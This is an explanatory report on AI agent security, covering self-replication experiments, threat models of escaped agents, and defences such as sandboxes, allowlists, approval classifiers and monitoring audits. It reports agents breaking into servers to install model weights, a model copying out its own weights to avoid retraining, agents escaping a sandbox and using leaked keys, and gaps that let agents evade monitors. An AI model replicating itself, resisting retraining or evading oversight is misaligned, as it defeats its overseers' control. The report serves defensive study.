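Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published their study in May 2026. They told each agent which server to attack and asked it to leave a working model and harness there. The server had one simple weakness, no active defences, and chips suitable for the model. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

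| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Runs refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
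| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Only the Qwen models, which are open-weight, replicated themselves. The Claude and GPT agents installed a copy of Qwen because they had no access to their own weights. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can break into a server and set up another developer's model.

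All three Claude models took full control of the target in nearly every run they didn't refuse. The rise from 6% to 81% came almost entirely from the later steps of moving the weights and getting the model to run. Those steps are ordinary engineering work, so a developer that improves a model's coding will probably also improve the model's ability to replicate, even without intending to.

The progress within each model family is better evidence than the comparison from which Air and colleagues conclude that Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4. In that comparison, GPT-5.4 had to install a larger model and used a different harness, and with only 36 runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

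The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. After one prompt on a machine in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to a server in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India, all without human help. The researchers ended the chain after two hours and 41 minutes. In separate tests of Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

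The targets were much easier than most real ones. The researchers had stored each server's login details where an agent could find them after getting past the web application, which real operators rarely do. The agents also didn't have to search for a target, and Air and colleagues think finding exploitable servers with the right chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. An earlier study by Pan and colleagues reached a 70% success rate with an open-weight model, but it gave the agent direct access to the new machine, while the 2026 study required agents to break in.

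Both sets of tests measure whether an agent can replicate when asked, but an agent with that ability may never try to replicate unasked. The institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. The researchers had trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The experiment shows that a model can behave this way under particular conditions, but it provides little evidence about how often those conditions arise in ordinary work.

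### Why a frontier model is harder to remove

An agent running on an open-weight model can often read its own weights, because they are stored on the machine it is using, but it may not need to move them. In some of the runs, agents downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face onto the target instead of copying it from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this.

A customer's credentials don't give a Claude agent access to the storage where Anthropic keeps the weights. An agent working inside the developer's own network is closer to the weights, which is why the tokens that OpenAI's agents obtained on 19 July were so worrying.

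Size makes the job harder still. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and the model runs on two H100 chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Qwen3.6-27B needs a single older chip at $1 to $2 an hour. Frontier weights can fill terabytes. In a March 2026 report, Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that the first model able to run long attacks by itself would need tens to hundreds of H100s. At the same rental prices, 100 H100s would cost roughly $180,000 to $290,000 a month, which an escaped agent would have to earn or steal without attracting attention.

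A frontier agent could still start the spread of weaker agents. Opus 4.6 did something similar in the tests when it installed Qwen on an unfamiliar server. If an agent did this without being told to, the developer could switch off the original agent but not the weaker copies, even though the original's weights had never left the developer's control. Protecting the frontier weights would limit how capable the copies were but would not prevent them from spreading.

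### Open models without a provider

An agent can run outside a provider's control without escaping, because anyone can put an open-weight model in a harness, turn off the approvals and give it a target. Qwen3.5-122B refused most of Palisade's requests, but the refusals were inconsistent, and anyone with the weights can train them away. If GTG-1002 had used an open-weight model, no provider could have banned its accounts.

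Mittelsteadt and colleagues say this could lead to highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which they define as AI systems that can plan and carry out sustained attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. To qualify, an agent must at least match ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million, which is how RAND describes a criminal syndicate. The Claude agents in the GTG-1002 campaign would not qualify, because people approved the main steps and checked the results.

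Besides hacking skill, such an agent would have to do five things:

- set up and maintain the computers it runs on;
- coordinate many copies of itself;
- obtain money and computing power;
- avoid detection and shutdown;
- adapt to new defences and improve its own abilities.

A human operator could take over some of these, for instance by renting the servers in advance, but each intervention gives investigators another chance to trace the attack. An operator who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to give the agent more autonomy. An agent that rents its model from a provider is also vulnerable, because the provider can close the account. For this reason, Mittelsteadt and colleagues think it more likely that such agents would run mostly on weights their operators hold. An attacker thus has reasons to want both a private copy of the model and an agent that needs no help.

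### When such agents might arrive

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest 2028 to 2030, based on a calculation they call naive. They assume the agent must complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 192 working hours, half the time. METR estimated GPT-5.2's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, at six hours and 34 minutes. That horizon must double 4.9 times to reach 192 hours. If it doubles every seven months, agents would get there in late 2028. The AI Security Institute's mid-2025 figure for hacking tasks was one hour and 20 minutes, which must double 7.2 times. If it doubles every eight months, agents would reach 192 hours in spring 2030.

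Both doubling times now look too long. UK AISI has since estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks, which would move the later date to about spring 2028. METR's estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023 would move the earlier date to autumn 2027.

Other assumptions probably make the forecast too early. An attack on a well-defended network may allow only one attempt at a critical step, so a 50% success rate may not be enough. GPT-5.2's horizon at 80% success was 55 minutes, and repeating the calculation from that figure with seven-month doublings gives mid-2030. The agent also needs all five operational skills, so the one that improves most slowly determines the date. None of the trends measures how well an agent hides from active defenders or covers its own costs. The late 2020s are a reasonable period to plan for, but the evidence doesn't support a particular year.

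### Whether escaped agents would last

An escaped agent might not survive for long. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think that early ones may fail to cover their costs and stop running. Anyone who looks can see large transfers and busy chips, and few servers on the internet have suitable chips. The invoicing company's servers couldn't host a copy, although an agent running elsewhere could still steal from them. The agent's goals might also drift, or its original operator might have built in a way to disable it, as the makers of some earlier malware did.

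But defenders would have to find every copy. Networks of hijacked computers have survived for years despite police action, and new drug markets opened within months after police closed the online black market Silk Road. If copies were running in several countries, those governments would have to cooperate, and corrupt officials in a weak state might protect some copies for a share of the money. The warning signs are also not always clear, since companies that work with AI move large models and run busy chips every day.

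Much depends on whether each copy can produce at least one replacement before someone removes it. Replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder, according to the security company Mandiant. In ten days a copy would have time for at least 240 attempts, and at a 33% success rate it would need only three suitable targets, on average, to replace itself. The supply of poorly protected servers with powerful chips therefore probably matters much more than time. The owners of those servers would probably notice an intruder sooner than average, because the chips are expensive and usually in demand.

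Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider it plausible that authorities would keep escaped agents to a small, stable population, much as they do with cybercriminals. For agents at the level of current open models, that seems more likely than quick eradication or unchecked growth. Old copies would fall behind as defenders adopted better models, unless the copies found a way to improve. But an agent can do damage quickly, as the three-day attack on Hugging Face showed.

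### Defences that serve both concerns

Some safeguards both protect the weights and restrain agents. If a developer's network allows connections only to approved destinations, a thief can't send the weights to a private server, and an agent can't attack a server outside the approved list. Limiting which accounts can read the weights, including accounts used by agents, also reduces the number that a spy or an agent acting in error could use to copy them.

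| Defence | Effect on copying and reuse of a model | Effect on harmful actions by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on where data may go | Blocks transfers to unknown computers | Blocks connections to outside systems |
| A cap on how much data may leave | Slows the theft of large weights | Almost none, because commands are tiny |
| Control over who may use powerful chips | Makes a copy harder to run | Makes it harder for an agent to start extra jobs or copies |
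| Well-protected servers at possible victims | Leaves fewer places to run a copy | Leaves fewer systems to break into |
| Encryption of stored weights | Makes stolen files useless | None |
| Human approval and an off-switch | None once the copy is elsewhere | Prevents or stops actions while the operator controls the machine |

An AI company can restrict which accounts may start jobs on its chips, and cloud providers can check who their customers are and refuse to serve those they can't identify. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, agents in an early round of RepliBench could navigate a cloud provider's systems but failed every identity check. Such checks would also hinder a thief with a stolen frontier model, who needs a great many chips.

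They do much less against small models. Air and colleagues note that Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to run on a high-end consumer graphics card. Someone who wants an agent without limits can run such a model at home, with no cloud account, no provider and nobody to approve its actions. Only the defences of the systems it attacks still apply.

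## Limiting what an agent can reach

A company that runs its own agents can decide which accounts they use, which computers they contact and which actions need a person's approval, though nobody can impose such limits on an agent that a stranger runs at home. The limits reduce the agent's authority, so they contain the damage whether the agent made a mistake or followed an attacker's planted instruction.

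### What agencies and industry recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the most detailed official advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with five other agencies, including the NSA, which announced it on 30 April (NSA, 2026). The guidance groups the risks into five categories: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected components, and difficulty in tracing what caused an action. Overall, it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could drop a repetitive task instead of automating it.

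Many companies have already gone further than that by letting coding agents deploy and configure live software. For them, the detailed recommendations on access are more useful than the general warning. These recommendations narrow an agent's access, which reduces its authority, although CISA describes them as limiting autonomy.

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief distinguishes deterministic from probabilistic controls. A deterministic control, such as a blocked network connection, applies the same rule every time. A probabilistic control, such as a classifier that screens for planted instructions, catches only some attacks. The Forum recommends using both, but with the deterministic controls outside the model's reasoning, so that nothing the agent reads can override them.

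The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA begin with technical controls, and the agencies expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations. More than one limit should therefore separate an agent from anything valuable. The agencies also want operators to test their controls before relying on them, with both people and AI systems trying to get past them. They would allow AI testers only where an out-of-bounds action couldn't harm critical systems, which is a sensible condition after a summer in which tests of AI agents harmed outsiders.

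### A separate identity for every agent

If the invoicing company's coding agent works under the programmer's account, the logs can't show which of them deleted a file. Disabling the account to stop the agent would also lock her out. Giving the agent its own account solves both problems.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a registry of approved agents. Other systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't registered. Companies should also compare the registry with the agents that are running, which could reveal an agent that somebody started for a trial and forgot.

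Commercial products now offer much of this. According to Microsoft (2026), organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, the company's product for managing agents, between May and November. In November the company began extending its agent identities to agents built on other companies' platforms, including those of Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI. It also announced controls that let a security team restrict a risky agent on an employee's computer without cutting off the employee's own access. The 50 million figure counts registrations, so it is weak evidence of how many agents are active or how well anyone manages them.

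Separate identities add administrative work, because someone has to own each account, review its permissions and close it. Common sign-in standards are also an imperfect fit because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, they assume predictable software and a single person or machine behind each request. An agent that works for an employee and hands parts of the job to three helpers doesn't match those assumptions.

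An agent's identity also doesn't show whether its request makes sense. In one of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's examples, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. Every log entry looks legitimate because the agent did make the requests. The separate account would help the company shut the agent down, but only narrower permissions would have prevented the payments.

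### Credentials that expire with the task

A standing credential works until somebody revokes it, so a leaked one remains usable if nobody notices the leak. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore wants organisations to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. It also wants systems to check permission at every request, because an agent checked only at start-up can keep using that approval after circumstances have changed. No agent should be able to raise its own privileges.

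*Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), a post by Cloudflare, which sells sandboxes, compares several ways to control an agent's access to outside services. The simplest is to put an ordinary access token in the sandbox and trust the agent not to leak it. A better way is to give the agent a token that only proves its identity, which it exchanges for a very short-lived access token when it needs one. The operator can cancel the identity token when the job ends. But many outside services don't accept such tokens.

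Cloudflare's own method keeps the secret, such as a password, out of the sandbox. The agent sends its request without the secret, and a gateway outside the sandbox adds it before passing the request on. This means the agent can't leak the secret, but a hijacked agent could still send a harmful request and have the gateway add the secret to it. The gateway therefore has to check what each request does as well as where it is going.

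Microsoft has also been moving toward least privilege, which *What's new in Microsoft Security* (Rayani, 2026) lists among the aims of the company's November updates. A feature now in preview lets administrators grant application roles for a limited time, when someone needs them, instead of permanently (Microsoft, 2026). This reduces standing access to sensitive functions. But a role that lasts an hour still covers everything its holder does in that hour, including things unrelated to the job, so companies using the feature still have to define roles narrowly.

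Some standards for connecting agents to other software let a user allow a particular tool for one task, or grant one-time access to sensitive information, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent can act but can't use the user's credentials. The Forum cautions that these protections depend on how carefully each developer implements them.

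If a job overruns, a short-lived credential can expire while the agent is halfway through a repair. After this has happened a few times, someone will probably extend the credential's lifetime to a week. Even a one-hour lifetime doesn't stop attackers who use stolen credentials within minutes. Short lifetimes also apply only to the credentials that the company issues to the agent. OpenAI's agents used keys that other people had left exposed, so a company also needs to remove old keys from its files.

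### Reading, writing and spending

An agent's job often requires much more read access than write access, and rarely requires permission to spend money. The invoicing company could let one agent read customers' billing complaints and another propose refunds, while a separate payment system enforces a daily refund limit. The limit would hold even if both agents were wrong, because neither can change it.

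The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends splitting roles between agents, for example between a "Reader" and an "Actuator", which takes actions. In one of its scenarios without such a split, a company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. An employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both and nothing checks whether this employee may delete logs. An agent doesn't need to be able to change logs to install updates, and the guidance recommends preventing agents from changing them.

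According to the Frontier Model Forum, the risk of data theft rises sharply when one agent can access private data, read untrusted material and communicate with the outside world, a combination some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". An email agent can usually do all three. An attacker can send it a message with hidden instructions that make it collect private emails and forward them. The deployer can prevent this by letting the agent read only messages from trusted senders or write only to approved recipients.

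A company could apply the test to its whole list of agents in an afternoon, but the test only checks for leaks. An agent with no outside connection can still delete everything in a database, so passing the test doesn't make it safe to grant write access.

Separating roles also creates handovers that can pass on a planted instruction. If the reading agent copies a malicious sentence into its report, the acting agent may obey it. The Forum describes a design called CaMeL that addresses this by turning the user's request into a small program in a restricted language. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces the security rules, so text from an untrusted email can't silently become a command. This makes the agent less flexible, because somebody has to write rules that cover its intended work.

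### Network allowlists and the gateway

An allowlist is a list of approved destinations, and the network blocks everything else. Without one, the operator would have to predict every site that an agent should avoid. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist where possible, with all permitted traffic passing through a monitored gateway.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's attack-testing team, treats network limits as mandatory for coding agents. If an agent can't contact arbitrary sites, a planted instruction can't easily make it send files to an attacker or give the attacker remote control of the machine. The other mandatory controls stop the agent from changing files outside its workspace or configuration files anywhere, since programs running outside the sandbox may act on those files.

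Allowlists are inconvenient for work that involves looking things up. An agent investigating an unfamiliar error may need a page that nobody thought to list, and someone has to spend time adding it. Lists also go out of date. If the invoicing company stops using a supplier but leaves the supplier's server on the list, the agent keeps a connection it no longer needs.

An approved network exit may itself be insecure. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) stresses that OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package store, the only network exit they were allowed to use. He also faults OpenAI for rebuilding the machine that ran the store in July without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. Green adds that in September OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS, the system that looks up internet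 addresses, to contact a remote chatbot.

A gateway must be secured at least as carefully as anything behind it. It should have few functions, get updates quickly, and run on a machine that holds nothing else of value. The operator also has to account for every service that carries information out, including those that engineers consider basic infrastructure. An approved site can be a risk if the public can post on it, because an agent could publish private data there.

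### Disposable environments

A disposable environment is used for one job. The operator creates it from a clean template, lets the agent work, keeps the result and deletes the rest. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend such single-use infrastructure together with limits on communication between agents. NVIDIA recommends it because a long-lived sandbox accumulates code, secrets and other valuable material.

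Deleting everything between runs would have helped OpenAI, whose later agents reused notes and access that earlier ones had left behind. Without those, the later agents would have had to start again. Deleting only the agents' own workspaces wouldn't have been enough, because the notes were in a service that many agents shared.

Setting up a fresh environment takes time, and the agent loses anything useful it stored in the old one. A programmer's laptop may contain years of small adjustments that nobody has written down, which a fresh environment would lack. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives this as a reason Codex restricts commands on the user's existing machine instead of moving them to a separate one. Deleting an environment can also destroy evidence, so the operator needs to save logs elsewhere first.

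A clean start does not remove problems in the template, so a database key forgotten there will be in every new environment. The company also keeps the result after it deletes the environment, and if the result includes a bad change to the discount code, that change can still hurt customers.

### Confirmation and delay before irreversible actions

Permissions alone are not enough for some actions that could do serious damage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends human approval for actions such as system resets, connections to outside networks and the deletion of critical records. It says the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, gives a similar list in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*: deletions, payments, changes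 to access, and messages to outsiders.

Keeping the list of actions that need approval short matters because people stop reading requests that arrive constantly. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only about those calls would need about eight approvals for every 1,000 calls, rather than 1,000. NVIDIA advises against reducing the number of requests by letting one approval cover all later actions of the same kind. Approving a connection to one server would then allow connections to any other.

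Irreversible actions are hard to recognise beforehand. Deleting a file is reversible if a working backup exists. An email to a colleague may seem harmless but contain a customer's bank details, and that disclosure cannot be undone.

A delay can help even when someone approves an action by mistake or without reading the request carefully. A new protection in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access, prevents anyone from permanently deleting critical objects until seven days after they were first deleted. Administrators can restore the objects during that time. The protection requires little beyond extra storage and a wait before permanent deletion. However, someone still has to notice the loss within the seven days, and a delay doesn't help once a secret has leaked.

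### Why a written rule is not a technical limit

Suppose the programmer tells her agent, "Do not touch the live database." This instruction, like a description of the sandbox in the prompt, only informs the model's choices. The database will carry out a deletion request from the model if the agent's account has permission and reject it if not, regardless of what the model was told.

SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a commentary by a security researcher, makes the same distinction between a policy an agent is expected to follow and a control that prevents it from acting. In ITPro, the consultant Daniel Card says alignment measures are "rules and guidelines" and "not hard stops". Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, compares relying on alignment to handling insider threats by hiring only nice people. He says this may lower the risk a little but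 is negligent as the whole plan.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, rates the strength of a limit from 0 to 4. At 0, nothing enforces the limit. At 1, the restricted program can ignore it. At 2, software enforces the limit, but an operator could reconfigure it. At 3, the core of the operating system enforces it, and nobody can lift it once it is in place. At 4, the limit is part of the system's structure. A written instruction would rate no higher than 1.

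Written rules are still worth having. NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to tell agents the scope of the task and any restrictions on it, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules. In Anthropic's Siren test, written rules and a description of the sandbox prevented most attempts to leave it. Many unwanted actions happen because an agent guesses at limits nobody stated, so stating them clearly leaves fewer attempts for technical limits to stop. A written scope also lets the company compare the agent's actions with its instructions afterwards.

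Rules and sandboxes may not fail independently, because the agents that ignore a clear rule may also be the most persistent, and so the most likely to find a gap in the sandbox. If rules prevent 90% of attempts and the sandbox stops 99% of attempts in general, the share that succeeds could therefore be higher than the one in 1,000 found by multiplying the two failure rates.

### Whether a sandbox is enough

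The breaches of July 2026 started an argument about how far isolation can solve the problem. TechRadar's contributor calls the escape a red herring. He says many sandboxes are badly built and lack controls that are normal elsewhere, such as separate privileges, and he thinks the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. He runs a company with an interest in the answer, but the fact that OpenAI's machine was unpatched supports his view. Card similarly argues in ITPro that defenders can observe and block everything agents do, because agents are computer programs.

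James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, also wants better isolation, but he looks to new tools rather than proper use of today's. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he says his research group published a paper in 2025 on new kinds of software and hardware that would make escapes harder. Some people told the group at the time that it was guarding against science fiction.

A contributor to SC Media argues that a sandbox can't be enough if programs outside it trust what the agent produces. His team presented seven case studies of sandbox failures in popular coding tools, all involving trusted software outside the sandbox. OpenAI acknowledges the same weakness in Codex. By default, the agent can change files only in its workspace and has no network access, but it could still put harmful code in a file there that the programmer's editor later runs without restrictions. OpenAI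 therefore combines the sandbox with training meant to make the model use its access as the user intends.

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, presents himself mostly as assessing other people's arguments. The incidents he starts from partly support each side. A more careful company would have avoided OpenAI's ordinary security mistakes, but careful configuration can't remove the unknown flaws that the agents also used. It can only prevent a single flaw from giving access to everything.

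Part of the disagreement is about what "sandbox" means. The word ordinarily covers only isolation, but the scheme that TechRadar's contributor favours has seven layers, including isolation, credentials, control over individual actions and audit records. A sandbox in that broader sense includes most of the measures in this section, so it is much more plausible that it would be enough.

Even under the broad version, an agent allowed to change the discount code can change it wrongly, and no boundary will stop it because the change is inside the boundary. The only way to rule this out is to give the agent no access to anything that matters, and then it can't do the job. Sandboxes should be much stronger than OpenAI's was. A fully disconnected one may be sufficient for an experimental model that doesn't need to contact anyone, but it isn't for an agent doing useful work on live systems.

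OpenAI and NVIDIA also disagree over how tight the defaults should be. OpenAI lets Codex read most files on the machine, because compilers and other tools depend on files outside the workspace, and it accepts that files containing access keys may be readable too. NVIDIA recommends blocking such reads. An agent that reads a key has few ways to send it out while the network is off, but NVIDIA's advice looks considerably better once the programmer turns the network on to download a library.

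### The coding agent with broad and narrow access

The effect of these limits is easiest to see by comparing two versions of the invoicing company's agent with the same model, harness and failing discount test.

In the broad version, the agent has a standing credential that can read and change all forty of the company's repositories, and it can contact any site on the internet. In the narrow version, its credential lasts an hour and covers one repository. The agent can propose changes, but a person has to accept them. The allowlist contains the company's code server and an internal store of approved libraries, from which the agent can only download. The harness contacts the model from outside the sandbox, so the agent's commands don't need a connection to the model.

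| What a wrong or hijacked action could reach | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories it can read | 40 | 1 |
| Repositories it can change without review | 40 | 0 |
| Network destinations | Any public server | 2 |
| How long a leaked credential works | Until someone revokes it | At most 1 hour |
| Access from a leak noticed after ten days | 9,600 repository-hours | At most 1 repository-hour |

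The 9,600 figure is 40 repositories multiplied by 240 hours, or ten days, which is Mandiant's median time for detecting an intruder. The ratio exaggerates the difference in likely harm, since an attacker may need only minutes to copy what they want. The number of repositories and destinations matters more than the length of access.

Suppose an agent tries to "correct" a rounding function that appears in 12 repositories, overlooking that one of them calculates refunds under different rules. An agent with broad access changes live code in all 12, while one with narrow access can only propose a change to a single repository for the programmer to review.

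Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a library's documentation telling the agent to collect passwords and upload them. The broad version can search forty repositories. If five contain a forgotten password, the attacker gains access to five more systems. The narrow version can't open the public documentation page, so the instruction would have to reach it through the repository or an approved library. Even then, the agent could find passwords in only one repository, and the gateway would block their upload to an unknown server.

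The narrow version can still do harm. It can propose making the test pass by raising the expected total, and a programmer in a hurry may accept the change. It could also copy a password into the text of its proposal, where everyone with access to the repository can read it. If the code server or the library store has an unknown flaw, a capable agent might find it, as OpenAI's agents did.

The restricted agent also does less useful work. It can't repair the same error in other repositories or check whether another program depends on the function it is changing, so it may break one that the broad version would have noticed. It can't read the tax authority's latest guidance on rounding or install an unapproved library, and its credential expires before a 70-minute job finishes.

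Suppose the company gives the agent 100 jobs a month. Seventy fit within the limits, 20 need one more library or website, and 10 involve several repositories. If a person spends five minutes on each request for an addition and 15 minutes arranging each larger job, the limits add 250 minutes of work a month, or a little over four hours. Some jobs will also wait overnight for approval. That seems reasonable for protecting 39 repositories, but a company with 100 times as many jobs would need about 417 hours of this work a month, enough to occupy two or three people full-time.

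The company can recover some of the lost work by issuing a separate credential for the ten larger jobs. This credential would let the agent read the related repositories but change only one, under the same allowlist. The agent could then see which programs its repair would affect. A hijacked agent could read more, but it would still have no easy way to send what it found to an attacker. Widening the original credential a little after every complaint would be worse, because the exceptions would eventually add up to the access that the broad credential gave.

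## Supervising, stopping and recovering from an agent

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can damage, but it can still make a bad change to something it is allowed to modify. A person or a program then has to detect the mistake, stop the agent and repair the damage. Having a person approve every action works less well as a precaution the more agents a company runs.

### Why people can't approve everything

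Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for harmless commands that a perfect reviewer would also approve, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so a programmer protecting her own company's database might refuse more often. Anthropic also has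 a commercial interest in showing that automatic approval is safe. Still, the decline is what one would expect if people tire of reading requests.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 200 actions an hour, or 200,000 in total. If software flags 1% of them for review, people must check 2,000 an hour. If a reviewer can properly examine 30 an hour, the company needs about 67 reviewers at any moment. Covering nights and weekends with people who work 40 hours a week would take about 280 employees. Flagging 0.1% would reduce the number of reviewers needed at any moment to seven, but the company would then have to trust the software's screening of the other 99.9%.

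### Checking commands before they run

A company can save people's attention by sorting actions according to risk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the coding product does this. The agent can read and search files without any check. It can also edit files in the project folder, because the programmer can review and undo those edits. Most other actions, including web requests and commands to the operating system, go to a classifier, a second model that can block them.

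The classifier works in two stages. A quick stage errs on the side of blocking and would stop 8.5% of harmless actions by itself. A slower stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged, which cuts that share to 0.4%. In the company with 1,000 agents, that would still be 800 harmless actions blocked an hour, enough to occupy 27 reviewers. Claude Code avoids needing a reviewer for each one by sending the refusal back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the job. A person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is at the keyboard then, the program ends the run.

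Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input so that they can't influence it to approve an action. The input also excludes the web pages and files the agent has read, so instructions planted in them can't reach the classifier directly.

In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the classifier still missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. If the invoicing company's programmer asks her agent to "tidy up the test data" and it tries to delete a database that other people use, the classifier may mistake her request for consent.

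In the later study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed. Asking a person about every command as well would therefore have raised the total only to 943, which is a strong argument against doing so. A careful person who sees only a few requests might still help, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

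Data from real use are less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, which means many programmers now approve each action only if they choose to.

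### Reviewing afterwards

OpenAI has relied on reviewing its own staff's coding agent sessions after they end. Entrelíneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI* reports that a model reads each session within 30 minutes of its end. In five months it read tens of millions of sessions and passed about a thousand to people, or roughly seven a day, which one reviewer could probably manage. But the low number is reassuring only if the model seldom misses anything, and the number of alerts doesn't show how many problems it missed.

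Reviewing a random sample of the actions nobody flagged is a good way to measure how well the other checks work, though it is unlikely to catch any particular mistake and always comes too late to prevent one. Five reviewers who each check 30 actions an hour can review 6,000 in a 40-hour week. If they find nothing wrong, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than one unflagged action in 2,000 is bad. With 200,000 actions an hour, however, there could still be almost 100 bad ones every hour.

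### How much a monitor sees, how soon, and whether the agent can interfere

A monitor can only flag activity it receives, so coverage matters first. When OpenAI first described its monitoring of coding agents, AI News reported that less than 0.1% of agent activity fell outside it. In a later outside audit, METR estimated that only about 75 to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

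The two figures may cover different agents, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But a gap of 6 to 25% is 60 to 250 times as large as one of 0.1%. In the company with 1,000 agents, it would leave 12,000 to 50,000 actions an hour unwatched. "Eligible" is also weaker than "monitored", since the system may fail to review some eligible traffic.

The pilot audit ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could study OpenAI's code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. The researchers found several weaknesses that agents could have used to escape monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the auditors haven't verified this.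 The auditors gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, from which they let OpenAI redact sensitive information. The findings describe the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the audit.

Delay is the next problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a newer system in which small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. An agent could therefore keep going for about an hour even if everyone met the targets.

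This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model runs it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so the total amount of computing used for monitoring is unknown. A smaller company might reasonably closely monitor agents that can change live systems and only sample the rest.

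Some problems are visible only across several actions. Coding agents normally read settings files and connect to databases, but connecting to a database after reading a settings file may mean the agent has picked up a key it shouldn't use. For its long-running models, OpenAI has built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. The monitor alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

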